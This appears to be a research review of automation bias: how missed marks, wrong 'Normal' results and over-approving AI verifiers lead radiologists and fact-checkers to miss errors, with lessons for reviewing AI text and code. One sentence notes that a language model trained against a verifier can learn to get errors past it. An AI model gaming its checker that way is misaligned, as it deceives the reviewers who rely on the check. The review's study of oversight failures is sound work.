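Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a scan that might show cancer. A British trial with 50 readers found that an early CAD tool had no significant effect on their average accuracy, but its 180 cases included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 60 cases with more such cancers. Half of the cases had cancer. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table shows how often they correctly decided whether to recall the woman for more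 tests.

| Case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Without those six, readers with the software recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54 percent.

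Some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random, because they added the second group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results. The readers with the software also did 9 points worse on cancers that it had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, but if these readers were generally more reluctant to recall women, the missing marks might explain only about 16 of the gap's 25 points.

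The readers don't seem to have noticed how bad the software had become. All 20 had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, and here it missed two thirds. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same share as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting, so a verifier that approves too much can seem to be improving.

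Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could mislead a reader, who may stop searching too soon or dismiss something suspicious because the software hasn't marked it. Asking people to look for themselves first may not be enough to prevent either mistake, because these readers were told to examine the films before looking at the software's output.

#### A wrong "Normal" on a chest X-ray

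In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, which avoided comparing different people. The sessions were at least a month apart. The radiologists had no help in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they thought came from AI programs but that the researchers had chosen. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. Four of these came with a wrong "Normal", and eight of the X-rays without cancer came with a wrong "Abnormal".

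The researchers also told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In the last session, they said it would stay in the file, and a box outlined any area the AI flagged as suspicious.

| Session | Cancers missed after a wrong "Normal" | Unneeded follow-up scans after a wrong "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
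| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A wrong "Abnormal" result raised the radiologists' error rate by 29 to 35 percentage points and a wrong "Normal" raised it by 18 to 30, so they weren't especially vulnerable to false approvals. The consequences are very different, though, since a wrong "Abnormal" leads to an unnecessary scan and a wrong "Normal" to an untreated cancer.

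The effects of presenting the AI's result differently are less certain. The analysis covered five radiologists and four missed cancers, or 20 readings per session, so the gap between 33.0 and 26.7 percent is about one reading and could be chance. Boxes made a larger and statistically significant difference, but an X-ray marked "Normal" had no box, so the boxes can't have pointed anyone to these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays and left them more attention for these. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times.

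### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. When readers used it, the median share of these 14 that they found fell from 71 to 39 percent.

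Eye-tracking cameras recorded how the readers searched. On the cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, down from 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as concluding that reduced search effort led to undetected cancers. But a 6 percent drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected their own readers had done.

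False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the chest X-ray experiment. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, readers cleared it correctly 39 percent of the time, up from 21 percent without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the AI gave its three marks suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 percent. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Readers may therefore have taken a low score next to a mark as partial approval.

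Readers may also have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, the readers with software also recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer. In signal detection terms, this reluctance would be a higher threshold for recall, with no loss of the ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

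Taib and colleagues advise setting the AI's threshold to reduce misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for scans with four or more. A lower threshold therefore adds reading time to every scan that gets more marks, even if readers are good at dismissing them.

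#### Whether experience protects readers

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a much higher error rate than in clinical use.

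Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI raised false alarms on harmless cases, the share that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers also resisted false alarms but missed many of the cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can examine a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but when the AI marks nothing, the expert doesn't know where to look. Both studies had few readers, so this explanation is tentative.

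People don't necessarily defer to AI more than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting it if it came from the AI. Final decisions were still less accurate with the AI (80.8 versus 85.0 percent) because the AI raised more false alarms.

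Showing people the machine's output only after they have searched may also help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who saw the software's marks after searching missed 21 percent of cancers, compared with 32 percent in a separate experiment where people used the software interactively.

#### From missed cases to the overall effect

These experiments deliberately include far more machine errors than radiologists would normally see, so they can't show whether AI does harm overall. Suppose an AI misses 10 percent of cancers, and its failure to flag them lowers readers' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study. Readers would then miss an additional 3.2 percent of all cancers. The AI would offset this if it raised detection of the other 90 percent by 3.6 points.

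RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and were more accurate overall with AI. Jessie Gommers, one of the researchers, said low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

### Rare errors are harder to find

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the remaining errors after a verifier has removed most of them, even if they don't trust the verifier, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. In that experiment, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

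The effect may be even stronger for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

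Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they may also stop searching sooner, but their ability to tell targets from other objects changes little. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to lapses of attention.

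Even so, the rarity of errors alone is unlikely to make a good verifier harmful. Suppose half of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer working alone misses 7 percent of the errors, or 35. A verifier that catches 99 percent of the errors and never rejects a correct output would leave 5 errors among 505 approved outputs, or about 1 percent. If the low-prevalence effect then causes the reviewer to miss 30 percent of these, 1.5 errors remain. That is more than the 0.35 that would remain if the reviewer still missed only 7 percent, but far fewer than the 35 missed without the verifier.

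In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, targets became 50 times rarer but the miss rate rose only about fourfold, well short of the fiftyfold rise that would have kept the total number of misses the same. Rarer errors could still lead to more misses overall if reviewers also trust the AI's approval, or if the errors it lets through are harder to spot than the rest.

The effect also seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which it appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which makes people more inclined to say so again. Most reviewers of AI text get no such feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them.

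The effect is hard to get rid of. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed remedies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. They tested another method on 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and pointed it out after each response.

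Airport screening already uses a similar method, projecting fake weapons into images of travellers' bags. A company could likewise plant known errors in the work it sends to reviewers. But in a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Planted spelling mistakes would therefore probably not help reviewers find invented quotations.

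### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, where cancers are rare and the AI's mistakes occur at their natural rate. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read each of the rest.

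The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier findings on detection and workload, as reported by Sánchez.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
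| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The upper end was below the trial's preset limit of a 20 percent increase, so the result rules out a large rise in missed cancers but doesn't establish that they fell.

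The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 76 more cancers found at screening with AI than without it (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the share found at screening would still have been higher with AI, at 78 percent against 74 percent, because screening found more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared years later, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) favours the first explanation, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast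 cancer.

#### Why less reading didn't lead to more missed cancers

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, one reader still read each mammogram that the AI scored low. The low score removed only the second reader, who had least to find in those mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the same version of the AI to Norwegian mammograms, where the AI gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that screening had found. If the same held in Sweden, only 13 percent of such cancers would have gone to a single reader. Even if that reader had missed all of them, the loss would have been smaller than the 29 percent increase in detection in the trial.

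The low-prevalence effect may still have occurred among those mammograms. The fall in workload implies that about one mammogram in nine got two readers. Given the Norwegian figure, a single reader would then have found at most about one cancer per 1,000 mammograms. In the game that Mitroff and Biggs studied, players missed most targets only slightly rarer than this. Because this group contained so few cancers, radiologists may have missed a larger share of them without much effect on the total.

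The AI's highlighting probably also helped radiologists find cancers that two unaided readers would have missed. The trial can't separate this benefit from the effect of assigning fewer readers, because the AI group had both changes. It also compared AI plus one or two readers against two readers without AI, so it doesn't show what would happen if a programme with only one reader let that person skip the low-risk scans.

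Such a programme would be riskier. In the Norwegian data, the AI gave its top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. It rated the rest of these cancers, which people had missed, as lower risk, though some may not have been visible on the mammogram.

### What carries over to AI text and code

When an AI code reviewer leaves no comments, the human reviewer is in much the same position as a radiologist reading a mammogram that the software hasn't marked. Most of the work is sound, and the person has to decide how long to keep looking without any sign of where a fault might be. The "accurate" label that some AI fact-checkers give is closer to the explicit "Normal" on Bernstein and colleagues' X-rays. A company could also adapt MASAI's design by using an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two people read a document, instead of whether anyone reads it.

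The size of the effects is less likely to carry over, because the people and the task differ. The radiologists in MASAI were moderately to highly experienced, according to ecancer. Less experienced reviewers may be easier to sway, as Dratsch and colleagues found, but they would also have caught fewer errors alone, so by the break-even condition they have less to lose. The task differs because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the image again, while checking a sentence can mean finding and reading a source.

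AI checkers for text and code also change more often than the system in MASAI, which used one AI product and one type of mammography machine. Even in breast screening, Paola Clauser, a radiologist whom Hall quotes, warns that readers who are used to a good system may overlook changes after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

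A language model trained against a verifier can also learn to get errors past it, whereas tumours don't change in response to detection software. A screening programme eventually finds out about many of the cancers it missed, because the women develop symptoms. A wrong date in a report may never come to light, so a company that wants something like an interval-cancer rate for AI text would have to recheck a sample of approved documents.

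Using AI may also weaken reviewers' own skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after the introduction, and the patients may have differed. If the decline is real, AI would look more useful in a later comparison of reviewers with and without it, partly because it had made them worse at working alone.

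## Experiments with people who check AI answers

People seem to check AI-written text better when an AI gives them quotations from sources than when it gives them a verdict. The most detailed evidence comes from the Google DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues. They also tested having an AI fact-checker judge the sentences it was sure about and leave the rest to people.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

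The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating counted as the truth. The AI fact-checker matched it on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Paid online raters, whom nobody had selected for skill at fact-checking, matched it 75.1 percent of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the raters who saw each sentence raised this to 80.6 percent. (An appendix puts the majority figure at 84.7 percent, which is still below the AI's.)

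The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, so Jain and colleagues used it to decide who should judge each sentence. The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and people judged the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on only 60.5 percent of those 280, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3 percent. Accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3 percent, higher than the AI or the raters achieved alone.

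The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds worked best on this set. The rule also leaves most of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The published figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 236 sentences the AI misjudged were among the 1,638 that no person saw, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5 percent.

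Letting the AI decide those 1,638 sentences was still more accurate than giving them to the raters. The AI was right about 92 percent of them, compared with 82 to 87 percent for the majority of raters, depending on which published total is correct. But nothing marks the AI's 125 mistakes as uncertain for the people who use its verdicts.

### Quotations compared with verdicts

The raters were better than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so it wasn't obvious that the AI could help them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 72 raters, and compared these groups with one that had no help. All the raters could search the web. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

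| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45 percent figure is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report that the fall from 61.5 percent was statistically significant, and they found a similar fall when raters also saw the AI's confidence score.

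Seeing the AI's verdicts and reasoning raised raters' accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Quotations helped less when the AI was right, but they didn't measurably reduce accuracy when it was wrong. They were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. One likely reason is that when an AI finds a useful passage but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a rater who sees only the passage can still reach a different conclusion.

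An AI's verdict seems to mislead people more when something else supports it. When raters saw only the verdict, their accuracy on sentences the AI had misjudged fell, but not statistically significantly. The fall was significant when raters also saw the AI's confidence score, even though the score was low for all these sentences. Another group, who saw one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", didn't over-rely on the AI but didn't benefit from it either, perhaps because the arguments were long and the raters ignored them.

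Raters over-relied on the assistant even though they had read that it was still learning and could make mistakes, and the verdict came with the words "could be incorrect". Every group with help saw such warnings, so the experiment can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without them.

The problem also wasn't simply a lack of effort. In a further test, raters earned double pay if they were right at least 80 percent of the time. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still did significantly worse than unaided raters with the same bonus. Every kind of help also made people spend longer on each sentence, so they weren't just accepting the verdict immediately.

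The experiment by Jain and colleagues is good evidence that an AI's wrong verdicts mislead people. It can't show whether wrong approvals mislead them more than wrong rejections do, because the paper doesn't report the two separately.

### What changed with practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the test of quotations with 264 raters. The majority judged 84.5 percent of the low-confidence sentences correctly, which brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when unaided raters judged those sentences. But the new group was open to people from the earlier experiments, so some raters had practice that the unaided raters lacked.

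A third round suggests that practice accounts for much of the difference. In that round, unaided individuals judged 82.7 percent of the full set correctly, up from 75.1 percent. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference. When majority votes decided the low-confidence sentences, accuracy after routing was 90.3 percent with unaided voters and 90.5 percent with voters who had quotations.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, seeing everything the AI produced (quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score) made raters less accurate. Their individual accuracy was 70.0 percent, compared with 74.1 percent among unaided raters. Raters who saw everything except the confidence score were also less accurate than unaided raters, but that difference could be due to chance.

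As the break-even condition predicts, raters who had become better at the task had more to lose from deferring to the AI. A company that tests an AI assistant on new staff could therefore find that it helps them but not notice when it later starts to make their work worse. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, since better raters may also have been more likely to return.

### When it makes sense to defer to the AI

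Over-reliance can improve a person's accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are. On the full set of sentences, an untrained rater who copied every verdict would have been right 87.7 percent of the time instead of 75.1 percent. In the third round, raters with AI help also did better on the full set than raters without it, though not as well as the AI alone. But a person who only copies the AI adds nothing to it, so the company might as well use the AI's verdicts directly.

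On the low-confidence sentences, someone who copied every AI verdict would have been right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for new raters working alone and 74.1 percent for practised ones. Routing deliberately sends people the cases that the AI handles worst, so this situation is common. An AI's average accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust its verdict on a particular case.

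Most people defer only some of the time, which makes the calculation less simple. Let a be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, G the accuracy that people gain from its help when it is right, and L the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The help improves accuracy overall when:

a × G > (1 − a) × L

For new raters who saw verdicts and reasoning, G was about 15 points and L about 16, so the help would improve accuracy if the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time. It was right 60.5 percent of the time, and these raters scored 2.5 points higher than unaided ones, though the difference could be due to chance. People can therefore over-rely on an AI that is less accurate than they are and still gain slightly overall. However, showing raters only quotations helped more, with a gain of 6 points.

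The formula also weights every mistake equally, so if false acceptances are much more harmful than false rejections, a display that improves accuracy could still make the results worse.

People can also defer to AI too little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI. In one, members of the public used language models to work out what might be wrong with a patient. They identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. More deference might have helped, although some of these users may not have given the model the details it needed.

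### A second AI that defends the answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the case of a checker that approves too many answers. Their 162 American participants checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of them were wrong. The researchers had produced the wrong answers by asking a language model for plausible mistakes.

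One group had the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the question and the AI's answer. A third group saw an explanation from a language model and had read that "a different AI" would check the answer. The researchers had actually prompted this model to justify whatever answer it received. It still sometimes generated objections to wrong answers, which participants also saw.

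| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them and the 30 percent error rate. The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people with the three paragraphs rejected more of the correct ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that the second group may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm it.

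Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm even more when errors are rare. Suppose only 10 percent of the answers were wrong and people caught the same share of them. For every 100 answers, the group with the AI explanation would make about 8 mistakes and the group with the whole article about 11. But about 6 of the 8 mistakes would be accepting a wrong answer, compared with fewer than 3 of the 11. Leaving aside the time saved, the explanation would be the better choice only if a false acceptance did less than about twice as much harm as a false rejection.

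Persuasion may not account for all of this, because participants who saw the explanation couldn't open the article, so many had no way to find the mistake. The group that caught twice as many errors couldn't open the article either, but it was given three paragraphs from it. A fairer test of persuasion would give every group the article and only some groups the explanation.

The explanation also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Their trust averaged 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the whole article. They trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. A checker that approves too much may therefore increase people's trust in the system it checks, which could make them less careful with that system's later answers.

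Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple answers, such as a place name, but for lists and summaries, people with the AI explanation were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article. Lists and summaries also take the longest to check, so reviewers would most want help with them. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a professional who has to answer for the results might be more careful.

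### Citations, explanations and warnings

Citations let people check an answer, but they can also make it seem already checked. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Reference links increased people's trust in the results by the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken or invented.

Blanchard and colleagues' review is more favourable to citations, finding that people are less likely to rely on incorrect answers when they come with sources or contain a noticeable inconsistency. Explanations alone make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. This is compatible with Li and Aral's finding, because they measured how much people trusted an answer, not whether they caught its errors. A citation can reassure readers who never open it and still help those who do. People who saw links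 in Li and Aral's experiment did click more and spend longer on the results.

People trusted the results less when the passages the AI was unsure about were marked in orange, whether or not confident passages were also marked in green. No group saw only green marks, so the experiment can't show how marking confident passages alone affects trust. The orange marks might have outweighed a positive effect of the green ones.

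General warnings seem to do little to reduce people's reliance on AI advice. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, medical students were equally likely to follow ChatGPT's diagnostic advice whether or not they saw a notice that it can make mistakes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for participants who discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

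More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people got better at spotting an AI's errors, in three kinds of task, after reading a description of where it tended to fail. Few people have time to check every answer, and such a description helps them choose which ones to check. A notice that any answer might be wrong gives them no basis for choosing.

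The review also found that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether they had doubts or tried to check. When someone accepts a wrong answer, it often isn't clear whether they never checked it or checked it and missed the mistake. These two problems need different remedies, since a prompt to check would help only people who hadn't checked.

### People who review AI-checked code

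Research on code review has mostly studied what happens when an AI points out faults, not when it finds none. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers saw reviews written by a language model. With these reviews, the developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had changed where they looked. That may be harmless, but reviewers who spend their time on minor comments have less left to find faults that the AI missed.

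*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what developers have written on the subject, lists the effect of fully automated review on quality and security as contested among practitioners. It also describes a feedback loop in which the volume of AI-written code makes reviews shallower, which gives developers less chance to improve. The DeepMind raters showed how much practice can matter, but they got that practice by working unaided. Developers who mostly approve what an AI has already passed might not improve in the same way.

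Few experiments have tested how an AI verifier's false approval affects human checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether AI-written code leads reviewers to trust machines too much, tires them or affects their skills. Such studies should include faulty code that an AI reviewer has passed without comment, since that is when a false approval would do harm.

### Badges that say an AI has been checked

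Several experiments have tested badges on AI systems, with mixed results. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each of four groups had a different adviser: a human, an AI with no badge, an AI with a certificate from a well-known testing body, and an AI labelled as mathematically proven to work correctly.

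Neither badge had a significant effect on trust or on the amount invested. People invested an average of about €51,700 with the AI that had no badge, €54,500 with the certified one and €56,000 with the proven one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The "proven" badge made people feel they understood the adviser better, although a proof of correctness explains little about how the adviser works. Later news of the investment's success or failure had a much larger effect on trust. No real money was at stake, and each badge appeared beside text about what the badge didn't guarantee, which may have weakened its effect.

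*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally made no difference, except that people trusted the AI more if they trusted the organisation behind the seal. In contrast, *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a certification label increased trust in an AI system and willingness to use it. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. The "TRUE" stamps on news headlines similarly made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp.

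A user who sees that a chatbot is certified still has to decide whether to check each answer, but a "verified" badge on an individual answer suggests that it has already been checked. Searches of the research literature found no experiment that randomly assigned such badges to individual AI outputs and measured how many errors people missed.

Some experiments come close to testing how an approval badge affects people's checking. In the DeepMind experiment, the group that saw only a verdict had something like a badge on every sentence, but it could say "inaccurate" as well as "accurate". In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people rated medical answers with randomly assigned labels that named the author as a doctor, an AI or a doctor with an AI's help. The "doctor" label made accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy but had no detectable effect on inaccurate ones.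 That is mildly reassuring, but the study was small, and a label that names an author doesn't mean that anyone has checked the answer.

#### What a proper test would need

A test of badges on individual answers would need outputs whose accuracy the researchers already know. One group would see the outputs without badges. The other would see the same outputs with badges on most of the correct ones and a few of the wrong ones.

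The researchers could then compare how often the two groups caught the same wrong output to measure how much harm a false approval does. They could also compare the outputs without badges to see whether people checked them more carefully when other outputs had badges, which might offset some of that harm. They would also need to record whether people opened the sources, because a rise in trust doesn't prove that anyone stopped checking.

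The badge would also need a known error rate, so that the researchers could calculate how much a sensible reader should rely on it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) used this approach to study how people choose between AI systems. It varied the share of bad systems and how much people learned about them, then compared people's choices with an ideal reasoner's. Telling only some participants how often the badge is wrong would show whether this information makes people more careful.

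The main practical difficulty is that a good verifier seldom approves a wrong output. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong and the verifier approves 10 percent of those, only one output in 100 is wrong but approved, and someone who reads 40 outputs will probably never see one. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share of errors people catch takes roughly 385 readings of wrongly approved outputs with the approval badge shown, and as many readings of the same outputs without it. If wrong approvals appeared at their natural rate and each person read 40 outputs, each group would need nearly 1,000 people.

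Giving everyone exactly one wrong badge among their 40 outputs would reduce this to about 385 people per group. People would also have little reason to distrust a badge that was wrong so rarely, whereas in the experiments with medical scans the machine was wrong far more often than in normal use. The same people should then return for further sessions, because the DeepMind raters reacted differently to the same kind of help once they had more practice.
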